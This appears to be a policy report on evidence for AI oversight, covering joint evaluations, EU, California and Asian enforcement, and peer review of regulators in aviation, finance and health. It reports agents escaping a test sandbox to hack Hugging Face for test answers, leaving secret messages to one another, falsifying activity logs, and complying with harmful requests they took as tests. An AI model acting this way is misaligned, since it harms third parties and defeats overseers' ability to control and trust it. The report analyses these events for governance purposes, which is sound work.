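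In the July 2025 round, some agents complied with harmful requests while treating them as tests, the reverse of the usual worry that a model behaves well only while it is being tested. One agent was asked to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number with it. It complied and described the task as an exercise. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English cases in which an agent seemed to know that its surroundings were simulated. Some agents carried out the harmful task while warning against doing it in the real world.

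In either case, institutes that used the same tasks would all record the same misleading behaviour, and E would be close to zero. Institutes that used different tests would be more likely to notice the problem. This is a reason to keep some variety in national methods, even though it makes the scores harder to compare.

### Access, skill and legal power

In September 2026, after leading AI companies had promised to let outside evaluators into their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* discussed how to make their results useful. The pilot supports the title's claim, because all three institutes had equal access to the same open model, yet their reading scores ranged from 73 to 83. Access determines which tests an institute can run, but the value of the results depends on its methods and on whether it reports them fully enough for others to check.

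Taking part in a joint test is also weak evidence of skill in testing models. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three rounds. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent round, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the grading guides. The published records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles, and either country may have run tests that were not recorded. Still, a country can be listed as a participant in two international rounds without having shown that it can test a model alone.

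Joint tests compare institutes' methods and skill, but not their power to obtain an unreleased model or what happens after they find a fault. The British institute and the European AI Office could get almost identical results on a hacking test, and reasonably use each other's scores, yet differ in both respects.

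## What developers and authorities do in practice

The consequences of a test depend on whether developers carry out their duties and authorities use their powers, so researchers have to observe both.

Outsiders can rarely observe what developers and authorities do directly, so they rely on the evidence it leaves. Developers publish safety frameworks and reports on individual models, file documents with governments, sign codes, disclose incidents, and sometimes delay or withdraw a release. Authorities send information requests, impose fines and go to court. The people who produce this evidence usually have an interest in what it shows. For example, a company decides what its model report omits, and an attorney general writes a complaint to win a case.

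Comparing documents can help outsiders spot possible breaches of a developer's commitments. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had compared OpenAI's safety framework with the release of its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in any model with a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that the model had reached that level, but that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. If so, the release would have violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Outsiders can establish little more than this without access to the company.

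Delays are harder to interpret. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in the summer of 2026. The pause alone does not show whether a law, a technical fault or fear of a lawsuit caused it.

### The EU since August 2026

The European Commission published its first list of signatories to the code of practice in August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and the list included no large Chinese developer. A signature is only a promise, but it lets the AI Office check the company against the code. Because Meta did not sign, the Office has to ask it what it does instead.

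The AI Office sent its first formal letters on 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the letters went to more than thirty providers. Some concerned the risks of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. Because the Office did not choose these companies at random, their answers will not show how well providers comply in general.

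The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about incidents in which their agents had broken into outside organisations. The two companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). This is early evidence that the power to demand documents matters, since an institute without that power could only have asked again.

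On 11 September a Commission spokesman also warned providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported. By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders that month wanted the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

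### California's first year

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers' safety frameworks are public, but developers send their incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), as its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. The office must review the incident reports, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. From 2027 it must also publish an annual summary that combines the reports and omits developers' names and trade secrets.

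In SB 53's first year, the public had no official count of filings. Legislators knew little more. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that SB 53 includes no systematic check on compliance, so the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. A lack of cases under the law is therefore weak evidence that developers obey it.

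The law's supporters see it as a first step towards better evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. It also says that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Until it does both, the state will have limited ability to verify companies' claims.

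### Hiroshima reports, Korea and China

The G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD runs a reporting framework for it. Companies all answer the same questions about how they identify risks, secure their systems and inform users, which makes their reports easier to compare than safety frameworks. The first reports, published in spring 2025, came from 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. But the OECD does not check the answers, and a company with poor practices can choose not to report, so the reports are better evidence of what developers are willing to say about their practices than of the practices themselves.

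South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The absence of fines in 2026 therefore reflects this policy and is not evidence that companies complied. Korea has acted more forcefully under its privacy law. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the privacy regulator raised concerns about its handling of personal data. Downloads resumed in April.

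There is much more public evidence of oversight in China. Its internet regulator said that 346 generative AI services had completed the required filing by the end of March 2025. In June 2025 it reported that the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps and agents. These figures show active enforcement, but mostly against unlawful content and services that had not filed. They cannot show how closely the regulator examines the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

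### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

National records are hard to compare because each authority deals with different companies and events. The Hugging Face breach makes comparison somewhat easier because several authorities had to respond to it.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on the models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

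Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had already told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. Until then, anyone recording the event in an incident database would have had to list the developer as unknown.

Accounts of what OpenAI knew differ. In its July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both could be true if the security team noticed the activity but did not recognise it as an escape. Mission Local reports that OpenAI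 has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from "a company blog post". The EU's powers to demand information took effect on 2 August, but they are of little use if the regulator does not know there is anything to ask about.

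The first outside investigation depended on OpenAI's permission. On 29 July the company announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would assess the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. METR wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

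The investigation's scope limited the report more than the redactions did. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been, or how well it had investigated and fixed its security failures. The report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but very limited evidence of how the company behaved, which a regulator would most want to know.

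### How governments responded

Stanciuc reported that the order behind the White House's voluntary framework for hacking tests came before the breach, though the framework could look like a response to it. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success.

Individual states went further in early August, when fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve all material about the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Official statements can also contain mistakes. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype that it never intended to release.

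California announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and it seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court order would probably matter more than the penalties. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit singled out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

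The UK's AI Security Institute has no power to investigate OpenAI, but in July it published an account of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during its own tests. Schwab and colleagues cite nineteen such events in ten test runs. The account helped show that the problem also occurred outside OpenAI's test environment.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published a brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, on 21 September 2026. It found that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe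 loss of control.

In its complaint, California dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and says the attack was entirely foreseeable, given how OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous. This account and the panel's can both be right, but they have different purposes. The state has to show that a company was at fault, while the panel was looking for lessons for other companies.

The bodies that questioned OpenAI differed greatly in what they could compel:

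| Body | Power over OpenAI | Known result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | None; OpenAI gave them access | A public report with a narrow scope |
| European Commission | Can fine companies that withhold information or mislead it | Two rounds of questions |
| California Attorney General | Subpoena, then a lawsuit | An admission of more than 80 losses of control; few internal documents |
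| UN panel | None | A public brief |

OpenAI's admission to California's investigators is the best evidence that compelling developers to disclose information reveals more than they volunteer. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI told the investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A subpoena does not guarantee full answers, however. The Attorney General complains that OpenAI supplied little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

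### Which duties applied

The reporting laws for frontier AI may not have covered the breach. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the breach with the definition of a critical safety incident, which is identical in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The only category that can apply without actual harm covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to produce it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

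Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably met the condition about testing, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability rather than to provoke a real attack. They were less sure about deception, since nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The condition about catastrophic risk looked hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

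A California official told the hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Sixteen days later, METR reported that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but does not settle whether there was a catastrophic risk. The order of events also supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the laws, that before reporting, a developer must establish facts that often only an investigation can uncover. Even if a report had been mandatory, it would have needed little more than a date and a short summary.

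The EU's AI Act exempts testing before release, and Euronews found that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. The Commission sent questions to the companies anyway, and their answers may help it decide whether it has a case.

California's lawsuit avoids some of this uncertainty by relying on older law. Its title page cites the state's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to all businesses. Florida had already sued OpenAI in 2026, claiming that the company had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). A comparison limited to AI laws would show that California imposes no duty to report the breach, but would miss the state's lawsuit, which is the strongest action any American state has taken over the breach.

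In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### What incident counts measure

The breach shows why the number of reported incidents is a poor measure of safety. A count depends on three things:

reports = incidents × share detected × share disclosed

If a developer has 100 incidents in a year, detects half of them and discloses 40 per cent of those, the public learns of 20. If it has 80 incidents the next year, but better monitoring raises detection to 75 per cent and a new law raises disclosure to 60 per cent, the public learns of 36. Reports have risen by 80 per cent even though incidents have fallen by 20 per cent.

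The rise in incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database between 2024 and 2025 is hard to interpret. Schwab and colleagues also cite a sharper increase in the OECD's incident monitor since January 2025. Both sources depend heavily on public reports, so they overrepresent events that journalists notice and companies that journalists follow. Incidents inside a laboratory are especially easy to miss. If OpenAI told California about all its losses of control, the public knew of at most a third of them. Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report near misses in the jurisdictions they mapped, so regulators never learn of many of them.

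Incident counts also depend on what counts as one incident. The breach of Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent. OpenAI also said its models had used four accounts on four other services during the same operation, and some researchers might count those separately.

A rate would be more useful than a total. The UK institute took a step towards this by reporting nineteen events in ten runs, but those runs tested dangerous abilities, so they don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Developers could report losses of control per million hours of agent activity, using a shared definition, and have an outsider check a random sample of their logs. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed a similar system in which companies would log incidents systematically and independent researchers would ideally investigate the most serious ones.

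Overlapping lists could help estimate how many incidents nobody has disclosed. Suppose a company's log contains 80 incidents, outside testers and victims report 30 over the same period, and 15 appear on both lists. The company logged half of the incidents that outsiders found, so it probably logged about half of all incidents, which gives an estimated total of 160 (80 × 30 / 15). This method works only if the lists are independent. Spectacular incidents tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low.

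### What a lack of fines shows

A regulator that has fined nobody may oversee law-abiding companies, or it may not have checked them. The number of checks helps to distinguish the two. With no checks, the lack of fines provides no information about compliance. If a regulator checks n randomly chosen claims and finds no breaches, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of breaches is below about 3/n, which is roughly 10 per cent for 30 checks and 1 per cent for 300.

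There are too few frontier developers for a regulator to sample 300 companies, but it could sample individual claims in their model reports, such as the claim that a test was run on the released version. It would also have to publish how many claims it checked and how it chose them. The AI Office's letters cannot yet be used for this calculation, because they are requests for information and went to selected companies.

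Most regulators have no opportunity to leave such a trace, because frontier developers are based in so few countries. The fact that Chile or Kenya has not fined OpenAI does not show that its regulator is weak. A fairer comparison would start with authorities that had a reason to act, for example because an incident affected people or companies in their country. German and EU authorities had such a reason after OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by Mission Local. Researchers could record when each authority learned of the incident, what it asked for, what it received and what the company had to change.

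### Crediting a change to one country's rules

OpenAI tightened controls on its research infrastructure when it disclosed the breach on 21 July, and accepted that this would slow its research. By 28 July it had also deactivated the experimental model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests almost four weeks later, and California issued a subpoena a month after that. Those demands came too late to have caused the July changes, but OpenAI may have acted partly because it expected regulators to step in.

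The timing of a change in a developer's practices can rule out some explanations for it, but seldom identifies the right one. Developers release much the same model everywhere, and CSIS found that the EU and several American states all ask for safety frameworks. If a company improves its framework, the rules in the EU, California and New York are all possible causes.

Comparing developers instead of countries would help. Researchers could record the share of releases for which developers commission an outside test, before and after the Illinois audit requirement begins in 2028, both for companies the law covers and for smaller ones it does not. If that share rose from 40 to 70 per cent at the covered companies and from 35 to 50 per cent at the others, the estimated effect of the law would be the difference between the two increases, 30 minus 15, or 15 percentage points.

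That estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Large developers might have improved faster anyway, because they have more money and attract more attention, which would make the law's effect look larger than it was. If smaller companies copied the audited ones, the effect would look smaller. Several years of data from before 2028 would show whether the groups had been changing at the same rate, so researchers need to start collecting it now. Even then, one company's decision could change the result, because the law would cover only a handful of companies.

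## Peer review of national regulators in aviation, finance and health

Governments have long sent experts to inspect one another's regulators in aviation, finance and medicine. The assessors read files that outsiders rarely see, interview officials and compare their findings with an international standard. This is often called peer review because many of the assessors work for regulators. Oversight of general-purpose AI has no established scheme of this kind, but three older schemes show what building one would involve.

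### Auditing aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards for airlines, crews, airports and air traffic control, which each state applies through its own regulator. ICAO began auditing these regulators in 1999, after a rise in accidents. It had audited 187 members by the end of 2024, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

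The audits cover eight "critical elements" of oversight. The first five concern what a state sets up, and the last three concern what its regulator does. The scores are averages for 159 states.

| Critical element | What auditors look for | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | A law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, staff and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules in line with ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
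| 3. State system | Authorities with enough staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and regular training | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Procedures and equipment for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing | Checks before an airline or pilot may operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections after that | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolving safety issues | Faults corrected on time, by enforcement if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

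Auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. The regulator has to produce evidence for each answer, such as training records or inspection reports. If the evidence is insufficient, the auditors mark the answer unsatisfactory. ICAO calls the resulting score effective implementation:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers / applicable questions × 100

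ICAO scores each state by the percentage of applicable audit questions it answers satisfactorily. A state with 490 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions scores 70 per cent. A country that builds no aircraft is not marked down for having no rules on aircraft design, because those questions do not apply to it. All applicable questions count equally, whether they concern training manuals or airline inspections. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score from the questions most relevant to operational safety.

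States have improved at setting up safety oversight faster than at carrying it out. From 2014 to 2024, scores for the first five elements rose by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 3.7 for the last three. In ICAO's Western and Central African region, the 2024 average was 83 per cent for legislation and 36 per cent for resolving safety issues. The invented country of Norvia, which has a strict law and a largely idle authority, fits this pattern.

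After an audit, the state corrects its faults, and ICAO closes each finding only once it has checked the evidence. Nigeria scored 70.12 per cent in 2023. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported that a team arrived in April 2026 to check the country's corrections, and Logistafrica's *Nigeria* gives the new score as 91.45 per cent. Such a visit checks only faults that the state believes it has fixed, so a full audit might produce a lower score. When ICAO compared 89 audits with the previous audit of the same state, 50 scores had risen, by an average of 21 points, and 39 had fallen, by an average of 15. ICAO interprets this as a tendency to improve, but such changes also make an old score a poor guide to a regulator's current performance.

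ICAO separately declares a significant safety concern when a state creates an immediate risk by, for example, letting an airline keep operating without meeting the minimum requirements. At the end of 2024, nine such concerns were unresolved in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe (ICAO, 2025). ICAO identified one more in 2025.

ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can bar it from their airspace. The EU publishes a list of banned airlines, which sometimes includes every airline that a particular regulator has certified. The US downgrades countries whose oversight falls below ICAO's standards, and their airlines then cannot add routes to the US. A weak regulator can therefore cost its country's airlines money even if they have never had an accident.

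The scheme depends on staff lent by national regulators, who made up many of the 114 auditors on ICAO's roster at the end of 2024. ICAO carried out 15 safety audits in 2025, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly* (2025). At that rate, it would need almost thirteen years to audit every member once. States also postponed seven activities that year, compared with ten in the previous three years combined. In ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the official who now runs the programme sees a need to explore time limits on old results.

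Regulators can also focus on answering reviewers' questions instead of on doing their job well. In air navigation, ICAO found that regulators often write guidance for their inspectors that mirrors the audit questions but doesn't explain what to verify or how. In 2026, ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to use a new set of questions on safety management, partly to help them distinguish processes that people use from those that merely exist.

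### Mutual evaluations in finance

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and its members evaluate one another. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* describes the process. The country under review first sends information about its laws and results. Assessors from other countries then visit, gather more evidence and draft a report, on which the country can comment.

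One of the report's two sets of ratings, technical compliance, covers whether laws and institutions meet each of the FATF's 40 recommendations. According to the website FinIntegrity, a country is rated compliant with a recommendation if it has no shortcomings, largely compliant if its shortcomings are minor, partially compliant if they are moderate and non-compliant if they are major.

Effectiveness is whether the system works, judged against eleven outcomes such as the supervision of banks and the prosecution of money launderers. FATF (2013) emphasizes this part of the assessment and expects the country to demonstrate its results in light of the risks it faces. Suppose a law requires banks to report suspicious payments, and they file 20,000 reports a year, but the police open only a handful. The country could comply fully with the recommendation on reporting and still get a poor rating for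 effectiveness.

The two ratings can differ widely. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The same report found that countries still had difficulty investigating and prosecuting offences and revealing who really owns companies, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force publishes report on effectiveness*. A new round of evaluations began in 2024, with a shorter cycle and follow-up focused on results.

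Effectiveness is harder to rate consistently than law because no single number of prosecutions is right for every country. Two teams could rate the same evidence differently, just as two coders can disagree about a legal clause. But a scheme that rated only the law would have missed the unopened reports.

The FATF can place a country with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" agree to a plan to correct them under closer monitoring. For countries on the "black list", the FATF calls on others to take protective measures, such as restricting financial dealings. Foreign banks may then ask customers in a listed country for more documents, or decide that the business isn't worth the extra work. As in aviation, the pressure on a country comes mostly from others' decisions about whether to deal with it.

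### Benchmarking medicines regulators

The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses the national regulators that approve and monitor medicines and vaccines. Its benchmarking tool has about 300 indicators in nine categories, including clinical trials, laboratory testing and market surveillance, according to the Gates Foundation, which supported the tool's development. Each regulator first assesses itself, and a WHO-led team of international experts then checks the evidence.

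The result is a maturity level from 1 to 4, on a scale that WHO adapted from an international quality management standard. Sathguru's *Africa’s Regulatory Transformation* (2026) describes level 1 as having some elements of a regulatory system, level 2 as performing essential functions in part, level 3 as having a stable, well-functioning and integrated system, and level 4 as having an advanced system that keeps improving. A country can have different levels for different products. In February 2026, for example, a team assessed Singapore's regulation of medical devices, which reached level 4.

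A low level mainly leads to a plan for improvement, while a high one brings rewards. Before approving a vaccine for purchase by UN agencies, WHO currently requires the regulator in the producing country to have reached at least level 3. Ten African countries had reached level 3 by August 2026. After a further evaluation, the best regulators can become WHO-listed authorities, whose reviews other countries can use instead of repeating the work. In July 2026, WHO published an interim list of 12 medical device regulators that could move towards this status (Eglovitch, 2026, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*).

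WHO's scheme comes closest of the three to what the AI evaluation institutes need. A small country that cannot test a frontier model wants to know whose results it can trust. A review of an institute's staff, procedures and records could show whether it is likely to produce sensible results consistently, while a joint test shows only whether it did so on one occasion.

### Whether good ratings predict good results

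ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since 1975 with a projection based on growing traffic and the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999. Actual accidents fell well below the projection. But aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period, and ICAO credits the audits only "together with other contributing factors". According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, ICAO also stated in about 2011 that audit scores correlate with accident rates. The correlation is weak evidence, because richer countries tend to have both better regulators and newer aircraft.

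Pandemics are a harder test of country assessments. In October 2019, weeks before COVID-19 appeared, the Global Health Security Index used public information to score 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics, and it ranked the United States first.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared two ratings of countries' epidemic readiness with how quickly each country detected its first COVID-19 case and how many deaths per million it had reported by 1 July 2020. Desk researchers compile the index, while visiting experts carry out the Joint External Evaluation, which is WHO's peer review. Countries rated as better prepared tended to report somewhat more deaths, with a correlation of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the peer review. The two ratings were largely consistent with each other, with a correlation of 0.82, but neither predicted which countries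 would do well in those first months.

Timing explains part of this result. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between the index and deaths per person in the major EU countries and the UK was 0.52 early in the pandemic, roughly zero by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021.

Age and under-reporting also matter. Well-prepared countries tend to have older populations, who were more likely to die, and better systems for recording deaths. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both in 183 countries. Instead of reported COVID-19 deaths, they used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number, for 2020 and 2021. They then divided these by the number each country would have had if people of every age had died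 of COVID-19 at American rates:

mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected at American rates for each age group

Suppose the American rates are 1 death per 1,000 people under 65 and 15 per 1,000 people over 65. Two countries each have 10 million people and 30,000 excess deaths. If 5 per cent of people in the first country are over 65, the American rates would give 9,500 + 7,500 = 17,000 expected deaths, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths is about 1.8. If 20 per cent of people in the second country are over 65, the expected number is 8,000 + 30,000 = 38,000, and the ratio is about 0.8. Both countries have the same crude death rate, but the older one did much better after adjusting for age.

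Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11, which could easily be chance. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. Allowing for national income, five extra points on the index were associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The 2019 edition of the index gave nearly the same results as the 2021 edition used in the main analysis, so updates to the scores during the pandemic do not explain the finding.

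The finding depends on whose death estimates one uses. The main analysis used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When Ledesma and colleagues switched to figures from WHO or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. They point out that those figures rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which could hide the failures of badly prepared countries. But modelled estimates can mislead too, for example if the model fills gaps in the data using facts about a country's health system. The team also had a stake in the answer, since it included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

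A later study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the index partly measures general wealth and competence. It followed 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but when the study separated advanced from emerging economies, neither group showed a significant link in most years. Smaller groups make a real link harder to detect, so this does not prove that preparedness was useless. Still, the result gives rich countries little reason to expect that a few extra points would save many lives.

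The components of the index are more informative than the total. In the Ledesma study, the strongest correlations with mortality ratios were for the general risk environment (−0.59) and, within it, government effectiveness (−0.60), neither of which is specific to epidemics. Another component covers whether a country has been through the Joint External Evaluation and a similar review of its veterinary services. Countries that scored higher on this component had slightly higher mortality ratios (0.17), but there was no clear link after allowing for income. Taking part in a peer review was therefore not a sign of lower mortality, although countries may have volunteered because they knew they had weaknesses.

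The United States came first in the index, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study had lower mortality ratios, which shows how misleading a good rating can be. Ledesma and colleagues blame fragmented state policies, early rules that slowed testing, and mixed public messages. An assessor could have found excellent laboratories in 2019 without learning whether politicians would use them well.

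### Pressure on the people who rate

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked up to 190 economies on how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments changed laws to improve their positions. The Bank then found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2018 and 2020 editions. China ranked 78th in the 2018 edition but would have ranked 85th with correct data. Outside investigators reported that senior managers had pressured the staff who produced the figures while the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. The Bank ended the ranking in September 2021.

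Peer review bodies face similar pressure because they also depend on the governments they assess. ICAO says its audit programmes rely increasingly on voluntary contributions of money and staff. Its scores are hard to manipulate because each one comes from hundreds of separate answers, each tied to evidence. Moving a country up seven places would require falsifying many of them. The risk would be greater for an AI scheme, which would have few members, including a few very large ones. If the US paid for a third of the budget and lent half the assessors, other members would reasonably question the US rating.

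### Certifying jurisdictions instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed applying this model to AI. A new International AI Organization would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". It would check whether a country's rules and oversight met an international minimum, and leave that country's own regulator to license and inspect developers. The proposal borrows from ICAO, the FATF and the International Maritime Organization, which does similar work for shipping.

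Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek certification. Certified countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. The organisation could require both measures as a condition of certification, so each country that joined would add to the pressure on those outside.

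Peer review of national AI regulators would not require governments to let international inspectors into their leading companies. An assessor would not need access to model weights to examine how a regulator handled its last ten models. This should make peer review more acceptable to states that regard frontier AI as a matter of national security.

The import ban would be much harder to operate than the certificate. A customs officer can see which airline a plane belongs to, but cannot tell by inspecting a car whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes. Many AI services also reach customers over the internet without passing through customs. A ban on selling access to the model itself would be simpler, but it would miss products built with the model elsewhere.

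The bodies that Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. propose for overseeing private assessors would complement such a scheme, but they would not tell one government whether another's regulator does its job.

### How far the analogy holds for GPAI

Aviation's audits rely on agreed standards, accident data and a market sanction. General-purpose AI has some agreed standards, very little accident data and a different kind of market sanction.

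ICAO can ask every regulator the same questions because its members have agreed on a treaty and detailed technical standards. General-purpose AI has some common ground in safety frameworks and the evaluation institutes' joint guidance, but no international standard sets the level of danger at which a developer must stop. Assessors could already check whether a regulator has staff who can run a hacking test, or whether it follows up the faults it finds, but they could not yet judge whether it has approved a model it should have rejected.

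A fatal airline crash is hard to hide, and states have a duty to investigate it. Even so, accident investigation was the weakest of the eight technical areas that ICAO audits, at 56 per cent in 2024. Outsiders know far less about incidents in general-purpose AI, because a loss of control inside a laboratory may leave no trace visible to them, and OpenAI publicly disclosed only a minority of its own loss-of-control incidents. Any test of AI oversight ratings would therefore face the problem that distorted early COVID-19 studies, in which countries with better detection seemed to do worse.

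The EU can take a general-purpose AI model off its market, but this sanction applies to a particular model and does not depend on how well the developer's home country supervises it. Sanctioning a whole jurisdiction would also work differently in AI than in aviation. Europe loses little by banning the airlines of a small country with a weak regulator, but if it banned American models because it judged American oversight inadequate, European companies would lose access to most of the best models. The threat would therefore be most credible against countries that matter little to frontier AI.

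Because few countries have frontier developers, a GPAI scheme could begin with a handful of regulators and institutes and visit each of them every year, whereas ICAO has to spread its auditors over 193 states. The visits would need to be that frequent because a thirteen-year cycle would outlast many generations of models. Assessors would be harder to find than in aviation. ICAO reports that 45 per cent of states do not ensure that their aviation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified staff, partly because industry pays better. AI companies compete for testers in the same way.

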